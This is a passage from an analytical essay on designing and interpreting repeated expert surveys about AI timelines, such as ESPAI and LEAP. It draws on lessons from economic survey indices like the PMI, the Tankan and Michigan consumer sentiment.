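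This is good evidence on that point, but it does not show that the 2023 NeurIPS and ICML authors resembled those from 2022, because the two waves surveyed authors from different years' conferences. The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose, from 73 percent in 2022 to 95 percent in 2023.

One of the largest known differences between groups of respondents shows roughly how much a change in who answered could move the forecast. In 2023, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39 percent of respondents whose background the organisers knew. If their share had risen by ten percentage points since 2022, the combined date would have moved by roughly one year. Even going from no such respondents to only such respondents would not have produced the observed thirteen-year change. An unrecorded trait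 could have a stronger effect, but it would have to divide researchers much more sharply than geography does, and its share would have to change a great deal in fourteen months.

The most likely explanation is that most of the jump came from researchers changing their minds during the period when ChatGPT and its successors were released, but the evidence for this is indirect. A fairly small number of people who answered both surveys would provide direct evidence. The organisers' test compared roughly 230 answers from 2022 with 875 from 2023. By the variance formula, about 75 people asked twice would have given the same precision if ρ were 0.8, and about 180 if it were 0.5.

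### The researchers who answered twice

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison for an earlier period. For a survey in late 2019, the researchers wrote again to all 352 respondents to the 2016 wave. They believed it was the first time anyone had gone back to the same people for a forecast of AI progress. Eighty-four people replied, and 49 gave usable answers that the researchers could match with those from 2016.

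Between 2016 and 2019, the 49 repeat respondents' combined date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, while the wider samples' date moved only from 2058 to 2060. (The 2058 figure differs from ESPAI's 2061 because Zhang and colleagues combined the individual answers by another method.) The wording was more consistent for the 49, who got the 2016 definition of HLMI again. The new respondents in 2019 got a looser one, under which machines need to do only 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker.

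The 14-year shift was not statistically significant in the main tests. When the researchers split the panel by question format, timelines lengthened significantly among people who gave probabilities for set years (p = 0.03), but there was no significant change among people who named years for set probabilities (p = 0.86). With about two dozen people in each half, a result that appears in only one format is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues blame the small panel and call for larger panels followed for more than three years.

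The contrast between the panel and the wider samples could be chance, or it could follow the pattern in the inflation example, with the researchers of 2016 growing more doubtful while newcomers expected HLMI sooner, so that the two roughly offset each other in the wider samples. A panel of 49 people is too small to tell which. The panel was also not representative, since 14 percent of those who returned had studied as undergraduates in Asia, against 29 percent of those who did not reply. This matters little for the measured change if both kinds of researcher revise their views alike, but it means the panel's date was probably too late for the field as a whole.

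In the next wave, AI Impacts tried to build on this by contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). These people got the questions they had answered before instead of a new random selection, so that the organisers could compare "exactly the same samples of researchers over time". This was the right design, and it could have shown whether the lengthening of 2019 continued or reversed, but the published summary gives only aggregate results. The organisers also compared whole samples in 2023, although many researchers had by then taken an earlier wave.

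### LEAP's repeated question

In its first wave, in summer 2025, LEAP asked panelists how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists assigned each level a probability, with the total summing to 100 percent, so an expected level can be calculated for each panelist.

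The panel answered the question again nine months later, in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for people who completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
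| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three quarters of participants ended within one point of their earlier forecast, which suggests that individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9. The panel started with 60 superforecasters, so at least 200 of the 264 participants must be experts. The standard error of the experts' change is therefore about 0.06, less than a third of their 0.20 rise. The superforecasters' rise was twice as large, but their group was much smaller, so the standard error is at least 0.12.

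LEAP surveyed the same experts again and detected a shift in their views over nine months that it might well have missed with new experts in 2026. If experts' expected levels differ with a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two separate samples of 200 would have a standard error of 0.10. A survey like that would miss a real rise of 0.20 about half the time.

The result covers only the people who stayed, about two thirds of the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters on the original panel. Those who left may have been less impressed by AI, or they may have been busier. If the third who left had not changed their views at all, the experts' average rise would have been about 0.13 instead of 0.20.

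The shift of two tenths of a level is modest. It is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percent of her probability up by one level, and one level is the difference between electricity and agriculture. The most popular level among experts is still 8, as it was in 2025.

### What repetition does to respondents

Taking a survey repeatedly also changes how people answer it, an effect called panel conditioning. The clearest evidence comes from households. In *Learning-Through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, Kim and Binder (2023) found that people's inflation forecasts fell and became less uncertain as they repeatedly took the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, a rotating panel. The natural explanation is that a person who has had to guess next year's inflation starts to notice news about it and is better informed by the next questionnaire.

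In a fixed panel, this learning looks like a change in public opinion. If people lower their forecast by half a point because it is their second survey, the matched comparison shows a fall of half a point even in a month without news. In a rotating panel where a constant share of households is new in every wave, the mix of new and experienced respondents stays the same. Learning then affects each wave's overall average about equally and cancels out when waves are compared. The matched comparison within a rotating panel is more precise, but it still contains the effect of learning. Because matching respondents corrects for turnover but makes the conditioning problem worse, an organiser has to look at both the overall average and the matched comparison.

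This should affect AI experts less than households, because most of them follow the subject for a living, but it can still affect them. LEAP's respondents write explanations for their forecasts month after month, and the questionnaire includes facts. For example, it gave 2 percent as a past figure for the share of work hours that involve generative AI, an early estimate that its source later raised to about 4 percent. An economist or think-tank researcher who had paid little attention to such figures would know many more of them after eight waves.

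LEAP's superforecasters are generalists, and they spend twice as long on each survey as experts do. If panel membership teaches people about AI, the superforecasters had the most to learn and the most practice, and they changed their answers the most. The public, who put in less effort, changed theirs the least. This pattern fits conditioning, but it fits equally well with superforecasters being quicker to take in a year of remarkable progress. If they were quicker, their shift is a sign of what well-informed people outside the panel now think, whereas under conditioning it is partly a product of the survey.

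The standard check is to recruit new people, ask them the same question in the same wave, and compare their answers with the veterans'. This would be only a rough check for LEAP. If expected levels again differ by about one point between experts, a test able to detect conditioning of 0.20 needs close to 400 people in each group, which is more experts than the panel has. The panel is so precise because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones, and that advantage is lost when newcomers are compared with veterans. A panel can therefore measure a small change accurately but be unable to rule out that taking part in the panel caused it. A sample of 100 newcomers would still be useful, since it could be enough to detect conditioning of around 0.35 or more, nearly the size of the superforecasters' shift.

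Panelists can also influence one another. LEAP lets its members see each other's answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the forecasts from each wave, so a panelist answering in April 2026 could look up what the group had said in 2025. ESPAI's invitations also linked to past surveys. Some forecasting methods deliberately show people each other's answers, because someone who learns that her forecast is far from the rest may find a mistake in her reasoning. In a survey that tracks opinion, though, this can make answers converge without any new evidence about AI.

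The drift can also move the average. Suppose five panelists give an event probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 percent, so the mean is 40 and the median is 30. After seeing the results, each moves halfway to the median, to 20, 25, 30, 35 and 65. The mean falls to 35 without any news, while the median stays at 30. Reporting both figures gives some protection, because a shift in the mean but not the median may only reflect people at the extremes moving towards the middle.

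The answers to LEAP's repeated question show some signs of convergence. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent, and level 8 was already the typical answer. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8, and the gap between their mean and the experts' fell from 0.36 to 0.17. But the experts' mean rose, and it would have fallen if the two groups had only been moving towards each other. Convergence may have contributed to the superforecasters' shift, but it cannot explain the whole pattern.

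Copying also makes the panel look better informed than it is. In LEAP's first three waves, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51 percent of the total variation in forecasts, and each forecaster's own uncertainty for the rest. If the share from disagreement shrinks over the next two years, evidence may have settled some arguments, or forecasters may have copied the group. If they copied, the panel holds fewer than 300 independent opinions, and standard errors calculated for 300 are too small. The organisers could find out by withholding the group's results from a randomly chosen half of the panel for a year and comparing how the two halves revise their forecasts.

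## Keeping questions comparable over time

Following the same people from wave to wave only helps if they answer the same question each time. Even if the wording stays the same for years, answers can stop being comparable because the event in the question happens or respondents start answering on a screen instead of over the phone.

### Questions that do not go out of date

For a PMI, a purchasing manager reports whether her firm's output is higher, the same or lower than a month ago. The question contains no date, named product or threshold, so a steel mill could have answered it in the 1930s and an AI chip maker can answer it now. It also remains meaningful next month, whatever happens to output this month. S&P Global adds one subjective question, which asks whether the firm expects its output to be higher in a year, and the target date moves forward with each survey.

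Firms answering the Tankan judge whether business conditions are favourable by their own standards. The question can be reused indefinitely, but those standards can drift. The clearest example is the Confederation of British Industry (CBI) survey, which asks British manufacturers whether their order books are above, at or below normal. An analysis by S&P Global found that the CBI balance averaged -15 in the years before the global financial crisis and -5 in the nine years after it. Firms seemed much happier, yet growth in manufacturing output had risen only from 0.9 percent a year before the crisis to 1.2 percent after it. Firms had probably got used to weaker order books and now called them normal. S&P Global compiles the rival PMI, so it has an interest in this finding, but the mechanism is plausible. Similarly, a pace of progress that an AI researcher calls "normal" in 2026 would probably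 have astonished her in 2016.

The Bank of Japan has left several known biases in its business survey. According to Kaido, firms' outlooks are too gloomy when the economy is growing and too hopeful when it is shrinking, and large retailers are always too hopeful. The Bank decided against changing the survey's framework to remove them, because a change could break the series and create new biases. Readers can allow for a bias that stays the same. The Bank does change the survey outside its core questions. For example, it added software investment in 2001 and research spending in 2017.

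Switching to a similar survey does not keep a series comparable. In September 2019, IHS Markit's US manufacturing PMI (now S&P Global's) reached a five-month high of 51.1, while ISM's fell to 47.8, its lowest since 2009. IHS Markit (2019) attributed the difference to the surveys' panels and questionnaire design. Anyone who switched from IHS Markit's index to ISM's that month would have seen a drop of more than three points that neither panel had reported.

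### From telephone to web

The University of Michigan has surveyed American households about the economy since 1946. Its Index of Consumer Sentiment combines the answers to five questions, and economists use it to forecast consumer spending. *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release* (Hsu, 2024) explains why the university gave up telephone interviews. By then, each completed interview took more than 90 dialled numbers and over three hours of an interviewer's time. The university moved to web questionnaires from April to July 2024, raising their share of interviews by 25 percentage points each month.

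It had prepared by running a web version alongside the telephone survey for seven years. The two versions of the index rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.97, but the web version was generally lower. Hsu's explanations are that people tend to answer more favourably when talking to a friendly interviewer, that they may choose "same" more often when they see the options on a screen, and that the two methods reach slightly different people.

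Answers to one question, about expected income, were not comparable after the survey moved from telephone to web. The share of telephone respondents who expected their income to stay the same stayed between 22 and 29 percent, while the share of web respondents ranged from 18 to 62 percent. The correlation between the two versions was only 0.14, so Hsu advises reading the answers from before and after the switch separately.

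The size of the effect on the main index is disputed. Econbrowser's *Why So Glum?* (2024) quotes an estimate by the economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi that the web method lowered it by 8.9 points, or more than 11 percent. The polling company Morning Consult gives the university's own estimate as 6.6 points. Tedeschi also pointed out that other consumer surveys had not fallen in the same way, according to Axios' *Why one measure of consumer sentiment looks lower than the others* (2024).

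*Consumer sentiment declines amid concerns about inflation, unemployment* (University of Michigan, 2025) gives 4.8 points as the smallest monthly change that the university counts as statistically significant. Spreading the switch from telephone interviews over four months put about 2 points of the effect into each month, well below that threshold. This avoided a visible break, but by July the index was still several points lower than telephone interviews would have made it, so a comparison of 2025 with 2023 includes the whole effect.

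In May 2026 the index fell to 44.8, below the previous record low of 50.0 from June 2022. The seven years of overlap allowed Hsu (2026), in *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship*, to compare this with the web version for June 2022, which was 46.3. On that comparison, May 2026 was still a record low, but by 1.5 points instead of 5.2.

Running the old and new survey methods in parallel before a switch cannot show whether the gap between them will change afterwards. The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) estimates that the Michigan index was about 10 points too low just after its switch from telephone to web and is now 25 to 30 points too low. If the web method were the only cause, the gap should have stayed about the same size, as it did during the seven years of parallel surveys. The Chicago Fed economists also doubt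 that the web method alone explains the gap, because most of the indices they compare Michigan's with are also collected online, and Morning Consult's uses the same five questions. However, their model treats any lasting movement found only in the Michigan index as error, so it would also count real pessimism that only the Michigan survey had detected. Continuing a few hundred telephone interviews after the switch would have helped to separate these explanations.

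The switch also improved the sample. Between 2015 and early 2024, the share of telephone respondents living in reliably Democratic counties was on average 22 percentage points higher than the share in reliably Republican ones. The gap in the population is 8 to 10 points, and the web sample now comes close to that. Switching to a better method can therefore make each month's results more accurate while making comparisons between years less reliable.

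AI surveys have used overlap on a small scale. In 2023 ESPAI's organisers wanted to add an example about reducing bias in AI models to their definition of safety research. They gave some respondents the old definition and others the new one, found no significant difference between the answers (p = 0.56) and combined them. When Zhang and colleagues loosened the definition of HLMI for their 2019 survey, they gave new respondents only the looser one, and AI Impacts considers much of that survey's data not directly comparable with its own.

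### One event, several dates

Wording affects forecasts about AI more strongly than it has ever affected answers to the Tankan. ESPAI randomly assigns half its respondents to name the years by which a milestone has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached. The other half give the probability that it will be reached by set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the 50 percent point for HLMI was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

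The organisers do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The resulting date, 2047, depends on that choice. If a future wave put two thirds of respondents in the fixed-years group, the combined date would be about three years later even if no one's views had changed. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the date also depends on how analysts process the individual answers.

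The questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) use fixed horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier wave, which the organisers noticed but kept so that answers would stay comparable over time. The Bank of Japan keeps oddities in its survey for the same reason.

A larger gap appears between forecasts for two descriptions of what seems to be the same event. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" requires the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 50 percent date for full automation was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI.

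Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the questions about HLMI and full automation drew different answers. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to go, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Some may not have considered physical work until they read "occupation", or may have pictured employers actually replacing people, although both questions were about feasibility. Wording has an even larger effect on some estimates of catastrophic risk.

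### Do wording effects cancel out?

Defenders of such surveys often argue that changes in the answers are informative even if the levels are wrong. If a question's wording makes every forecast date ten years too late, it does so in every wave, so the error cancels when one wave is subtracted from the next. A shift from 30 years away to 20 is recorded as a shift from 40 to 30, the same ten-year change.

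This works only if the wording adds a fixed number of years. The wording might instead multiply the number of years, so that people who think about occupations give a date several times further away. A shift from 30 years to 20 would then become a shift from, say, 120 to 80. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The table shows the number of years from each survey to each 50 percent date.

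| Wave | HLMI | Full automation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 years | about 120 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 38 years | 142 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 years | 93 years | 3.9 |

The ratio hardly changed from 2022 to 2023, because both dates moved earlier by 34 percent of their distance from 2022. The wording effect therefore nearly cancels when changes are measured as proportions, and both questions show about the same revision in researchers' views. It did not cancel from 2016 to 2022, when the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the full automation date moved about 25 years later. Some of that difference is probably noise, because forecasts for the next century are unstable, but readers would have concluded from the HLMI question alone that nothing had changed, and from the full automation question alone that researchers had become much more doubtful.

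The organisers also repeated 32 questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry. The predicted dates moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so a shift of a third would have meant roughly three years. The tasks are different events from HLMI, so there is no reason for their dates to move by the same proportion. Still, the same survey could be cited to show that researchers' timelines shortened by one year, 13 years or 48 years in 2023. Reporting each question's change as a share of the remaining time would be more informative than any of these figures.

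### When the event happens

A question about when AI will reach a milestone becomes outdated once AI reaches it. ESPAI's organisers kept all the tasks from 2016 in later waves, including any that AI could already do. Respondents then have to estimate when something possible will become possible, but dropping such tasks would distort the average. Suppose a list has three tasks that are 1, 6 and 11 years away, an average of 6. A year later AI can do the nearest one, as expected, and the others are 5 and 10 years away. If the organisers drop the completed task, the average rises to 7.5 years, as if experts had become more pessimistic. If they keep it and count it as zero, the average correctly falls to 5. However, completed tasks cannot move any earlier, so keeping them makes the average shift look smaller. This may partly explain why the 32 tasks moved so little.

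Surveys have no reason to keep asking when AI will reach a single achievement after it has done so. In 2023, ESPAI respondents expected AI to be able to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of those problems by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. If AI does so, LEAP can score the 2025 forecasts, but it would learn nothing by repeating the question.

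Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, similarly stop being useful as models improve. LEAP's fifth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, included a question about ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. Panelists estimated when an AI system would beat the score that a group of superforecasters had set in 2024, and the median expert estimate was 2030. By September the best models were approaching superforecasters' accuracy, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

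In one case, the facts behind a question changed while the survey was open. In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about a measure by the evaluation group METR. It tracks the longest software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May METR added a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year had been exceeded with more than seven months to go. Panelists who answered in April therefore had quite different information from those who answered in the last days of the survey.

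Organisers could borrow a method from price indices. When a product is discontinued, statisticians measure the old and new items side by side for a while before dropping the old one. For a benchmark, LEAP would ask about both the old test and the harder one in the same wave, then report changes only within each test. This would still show whether experts raised or lowered their forecasts, but it can't put the two tests on one scale.

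Some ESPAI questions cannot expire in this way because they refer to an event instead of a date or a test. One is about the chance that technological progress will become explosively faster within two years of HLMI. The median answer was 20 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers may not have changed their minds on this, even as they moved their forecast for HLMI 13 years closer. Or many may have given a round number to a question they found hard to picture, in which case the answers are comparable across years but carry little information.

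### Two dates that do not form a series

ESPAI's latest published date for HLMI, from the 2023 wave, is 2047. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The two groups answered different questions, because Grace and colleagues define HLMI differently from how the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI, so the three-year gap is not evidence that experts have become more cautious.

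| | ESPAI: HLMI | LEAP: AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025, on at least 90 percent of those tasks |
| Cost | Below that of human workers | Up to five times that of human labour |
| Availability | Feasible, even if nobody uses it | On sale |
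| Judge | None named | A majority of LEAP panelists |
| Assumption | Science continues without major disruption | The panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |

Most of LEAP's conditions are easier to meet, which should make its date earlier. For example, a system that writes excellent legal briefs but cannot wire a house could count as AGI but not as HLMI. However, LEAP also requires a commercial product and the agreement of a panel, which pushes its date later. The net effect is unknown because no group of experts has answered both questions.

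LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 also describe different quantities. The median LEAP expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is the median date assuming this happens. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 80 percent of 50 percent, or 40 percent. The same adjustment lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2065 from 75 percent to 60 percent. The chance therefore reaches 50 percent sometime in the late 2050s, about ten years after ESPAI's date. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but it shows that the three-year gap between the two dates means very little.

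The institute's post about the wave also gives two versions of the definition. The main text uses the one in the table, while a footnote refers to beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile. If LEAP repeats the question, it should settle on one of them. The main definition specifies the human professionals of 2025, and fixing the year this way is a good model for any long-running survey. Lawyers and programmers who work with AI will presumably get better at their jobs, and without a fixed year the standard would rise with them.

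The better evidence on whether experts became more cautious comes from LEAP's question on the Technological Richter Scale, where the same people expected more from AI in 2026 than in 2025. The scale compares AI with past technologies, which will not change between waves. But this was the first question LEAP had repeated, and it took nine months to do so. LEAP's changing themes, such as AI research and development in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, let it cover far more than a PMI does, but they also left it with only one trend to show in that time.

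### The three-scenario question

Repeating a question is useful only if people know what the first answers meant. LEAP's first wave described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent.

Panelists were asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not for the chance of each scenario. The problem came to light after Bouchard (2025) criticised the question on other grounds in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard compared it with an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to get 55 percent of the vote may have a far higher than 55 percent chance of winning.

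A pseudonymous writer, titotal, then worked out how much the difference matters. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23 percent chance that progress will be rapid. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it is, and 20 percent to choose it by mistake if it is not. She therefore expects about 36 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20). If she answers honestly, she will give 36 to the question LEAP asked, even though her answer to the question it reported would be 23.

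Under the same assumptions, if the average answer of 23 percent was a forecast of the panel's votes, it implies only about a 4 percent chance of rapid progress, because 0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × 20 is about 23. If panelists ignored the wording and gave their own probability, the implied chance is 23 percent. At least one panelist, a superforecaster, said afterwards that he had misread the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too. The description of the three scenarios was three and a half pages long, with no reminder of the question at the end.

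The institute accepted the point and by early December 2025 had reworded its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the design because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote of the panel gives the organisers something to score. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. That is fair, as the question was one of 18, but it was also one of the few about the overall speed of AI progress, and newspapers are more likely to quote it than a forecast of electricity demand. titotal proposes asking for the panelist's own probability first and for the panel's likely vote separately, so that only the second answer needs scoring.

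Bouchard originally objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that panelists had no option for less. Making it the lowest option could pull everyone's answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, another of the report's authors, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so someone who expected stagnation could pick the slow scenario. He added that a few people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The only way to measure this effect would be to give a random half of the panel a version that adds a near-stagnation scenario. The scenarios also become dated, as any milestone does. METR's May 2026 reading makes the software part of the slow scenario look much less ambitious than it did in 2025.

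The correction fixed the description of the results, but panelists had already answered the unclear question. If LEAP asks it again in clearer words, some of the change in answers will come from panelists understanding it better. LEAP could separate this effect from changes in belief by giving half the panel the old wording and half the new, much as Michigan did with its telephone and web surveys.

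### How "bullish" were the superforecasters?

A second dispute was about how to summarize a Wave 5 result. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench score by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of them expected an early date because they thought the benchmark was easy to beat for reasons other than skill.

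Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, quoted some of these reasons from the full report. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024. Many questions were about weather, sport and financial data, where computers have an advantage. The organisers also tested several AI systems every two weeks, and one panelist wrote that with enough attempts, a system would eventually beat the human score "by chance".

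The complaint identifies a real weakness of questions tied to benchmarks, although the company has an obvious interest in how people rate machines against superforecasters. The blog post also did mention that the milestone's significance was debated. A panelist who expects AI to become wise and one who expects a flawed test to be beaten early will both answer 2028. If the median then moves, readers cannot tell whether panelists changed their minds about AI or about the test. LEAP asks for written reasons, which help, but only people who read beyond the summary will see them.

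### Three questions an AI panel could keep

An AI panel could begin each wave with a few questions modeled on those in the PMI. The three below are a proposal and do not come from any existing survey. Respondents would answer them every three months, with the same three options in the same order each time.

1. Compared with three months ago, is the share of your own work that AI does for you higher, about the same or lower?
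2. Compared with three months ago, do you expect AI to change society over the next ten years more, about as much or less?
3. Compared with three months ago, is it easier, about as hard or harder for developers to notice and correct unwanted behaviour in their most capable AI systems?

None of the questions mentions a specific model, benchmark or calendar year, or uses contested terms such as AGI. What counts as "most capable" changes as the technology does, and "your own work" covers whatever researchers are doing in 2045.

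The question about the respondent's own work is the most like a PMI question. Some companies could check the answers against records of their staff's AI use. The question may also suit industry panelists who skip other questions to protect confidential information, since answering "higher" reveals little of it. However, once AI does nearly all of a respondent's work, they can only answer "the same".

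Expectations for the next ten years are a matter of opinion, and the answers may always lean in one direction, as the outlooks of Japanese retailers do. If 60 percent of experts answer "more" in a typical quarter, then 60 is the normal reading and a fall to 45 would be notable. Panelists must also remember what they thought three months earlier, and people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. Since the panel is fixed, the organisers could test this by sometimes also asking for a number and comparing it with the one the same panelist gave earlier.

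The question about unwanted behaviour would be the hardest to answer well. Few people outside the leading companies can observe such behaviour directly, and respondents may interpret "unwanted" differently. The organisers would need to publish the answers of people who work on these systems separately from everyone else's. Even so, the question would provide regular data on a subject where one-off polls mostly cover outcomes decades away.

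The order of the questions matters as much as their wording. The recurring questions should come first in the questionnaire, before the wave's theme, such as robots or war, can influence the answers. The Michigan survey asks about political affiliation at the end for the same reason. The Bank of Japan piloted its questions about future prices before adding them to the Tankan in 2014, and an AI panel should likewise test two or three wordings on random groups before choosing one. The organisers should then avoid changing it, even to improve it. When a wording becomes outdated, they should run the old and new versions together for at least a year.

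Comparative questions don't measure levels. If experts answered "higher" every quarter for five years, the share of their work done by AI might have risen from 5% to 10%, or from 10% to 90%. Asking for the actual percentage once a year would fill that gap.

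## Turning answers into a diffusion index

An AI panel that asked PMI-style questions would collect hundreds of answers reading "higher", "about the same" or "lower", and its organisers would have to turn them into a number that readers can follow from wave to wave. Business surveys have two standard formulas for this. If U, S and D are the percentages of respondents who answer "up", "same" and "down", then

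PMI index = U + S/2

balance = U − D

The PMI form counts each "same" as half an "up". It runs from 0 to 100 and equals 50 when ups and downs are equally common. The balance, which the Tankan uses, runs from −100 to +100 and equals 0 at the same point. Since the three shares add up to 100, S is 100 − U − D, and putting this into the first formula gives the conversion:

PMI index = U + (100 − U − D)/2 = 50 + balance/2

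*Why Use a Diffusion Index?* (Pinto and Waddell 2022) applies both formulas to one set of answers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, where Pinto and Waddell work, asks firms every month whether they have more employees than the month before. In the example, 63 of 132 firms report more (47.7 percent), 44 the same number (33.3 percent) and 25 fewer (18.9 percent). The balance is 47.7 − 18.9 = 28.8, which the Richmond Fed would publish as 29. The PMI index is 47.7 plus half of 33.3, or 64.4, which is also 50 plus half the balance.

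The two forms contain the same information, but a one-point move in a PMI equals a two-point move in a balance. In March 2026, the Tankan's balance for large manufacturers was +17, while 15 research institutes polled by Jiji Press had expected +16. That one-point difference would have been half a point on the PMI scale.

Rescaling a balance as a diffusion index does not change what the survey asked. JILPT's *Business Conditions*, a table kept by a Japanese labour research institute, shows the Tankan balance for large non-manufacturers between +33 and +35 in every quarter from March 2024 to September 2025. These firms were doing well throughout, but not necessarily better each quarter. A balance of +34 converts to 67, but a PMI of 67 over the same period would mean that far more firms improved than worsened every month.

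### Combining several questions

ISM's headline figure is the plain average of five indices: new orders, production, employment, supplier deliveries and inventories. According to the data company Haver Analytics, the survey has over 400 respondents from 18 industries. S&P Global uses nearly the same five items but gives more weight to those that tend to move first. New orders count for 30 percent, output for 25, employment for 20, delivery times for 15 and stocks of purchases for 10. S&P Global says these weights are one reason the two American PMIs can point in opposite directions.

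The ifo Institute combines two balances, one for firms' current situation and one for their expectations over the next six months:

climate = √((situation + 200) × (expectations + 200)) − 200

Adding 200 keeps both terms positive, so the square root always exists. The result is close to the ordinary average but falls slightly below it when the two parts differ. If the situation is +20 and expectations are −20, the climate balance is −1.0 instead of 0. The institute then rescales the series so that a base year averages 100. If the climate balance averaged +20 in the base year, a balance of 0 would appear as 90.9. A published value of 100 therefore means that the climate is as good as the base-year average, not that it is neutral.

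ISM's neutral point of 50 follows from the formula, but it applies only to manufacturing. For the whole economy, ISM estimates a lower threshold from past data and can revise it. *Manufacturing PMI® at 47.9%*, ISM's report for December 2025, put the threshold at 42.3 and counted December as the 68th month in a row of overall growth. By April 2026 ISM had raised the threshold to 47.5 and counted April as the 18th month. With the old threshold, it would have been the 72nd. The new estimate shortened the run by four and a half years without any change in the survey answers.

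Seasonal adjustment removes patterns that recur every year. Moody's Analytics describes it as the last step in ISM's calculation. Suppose the raw index for new orders averages 47 in December and 50 over the whole year, because many factories wind down for the holidays. The statistician divides the December figure by 47/50, or 0.94, so a raw 48 becomes 51.1. The raw figure means that more firms reported falls than rises, but the margin was smaller than usual for December. An AI panel that asked researchers how much of their work AI does might find a similar pattern around conference deadlines, but its organisers would need several years of survey waves to estimate it.

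### Slow deliveries in a pandemic

Averaging several measures into one index assumes that a rise in each means the same thing. ISM asks whether suppliers are delivering more slowly than the month before, and it counts slower deliveries as a sign of growth. This makes sense in an ordinary expansion, because suppliers with full order books take longer to deliver. In the spring of 2020, however, deliveries slowed because the pandemic had shut factories and disrupted transport.

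| Component | ISM reading, April 2020 | ISM weight | S&P Global weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New orders | 27.1 | 20% | 30% |
| Production | 27.5 | 20% | 25% |
| Employment | 27.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Supplier deliveries | 76.0 | 20% | 15% |
| Inventories | 49.7 | 20% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | 41.6 | 36.9 |

ISM published 41.5, which differs from the table only by rounding. If the deliveries index had been a neutral 50, the average would have been 36.4, so the disruption made the worst month of the slump look about five points better. In March 2020 the headline was 49.1, close to neutral, with deliveries at 65.0 and new orders already down to 42.2. S&P Global's weights would have removed only part of the distortion.

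The problem has returned on a smaller scale. Haver Analytics reports a deliveries index of 60.6 for April and May 2026 and interprets this as a sign that supplies are hard to get. That reading accounts for 2.1 of the 2.7 points by which ISM's headline index exceeded 50 in April.

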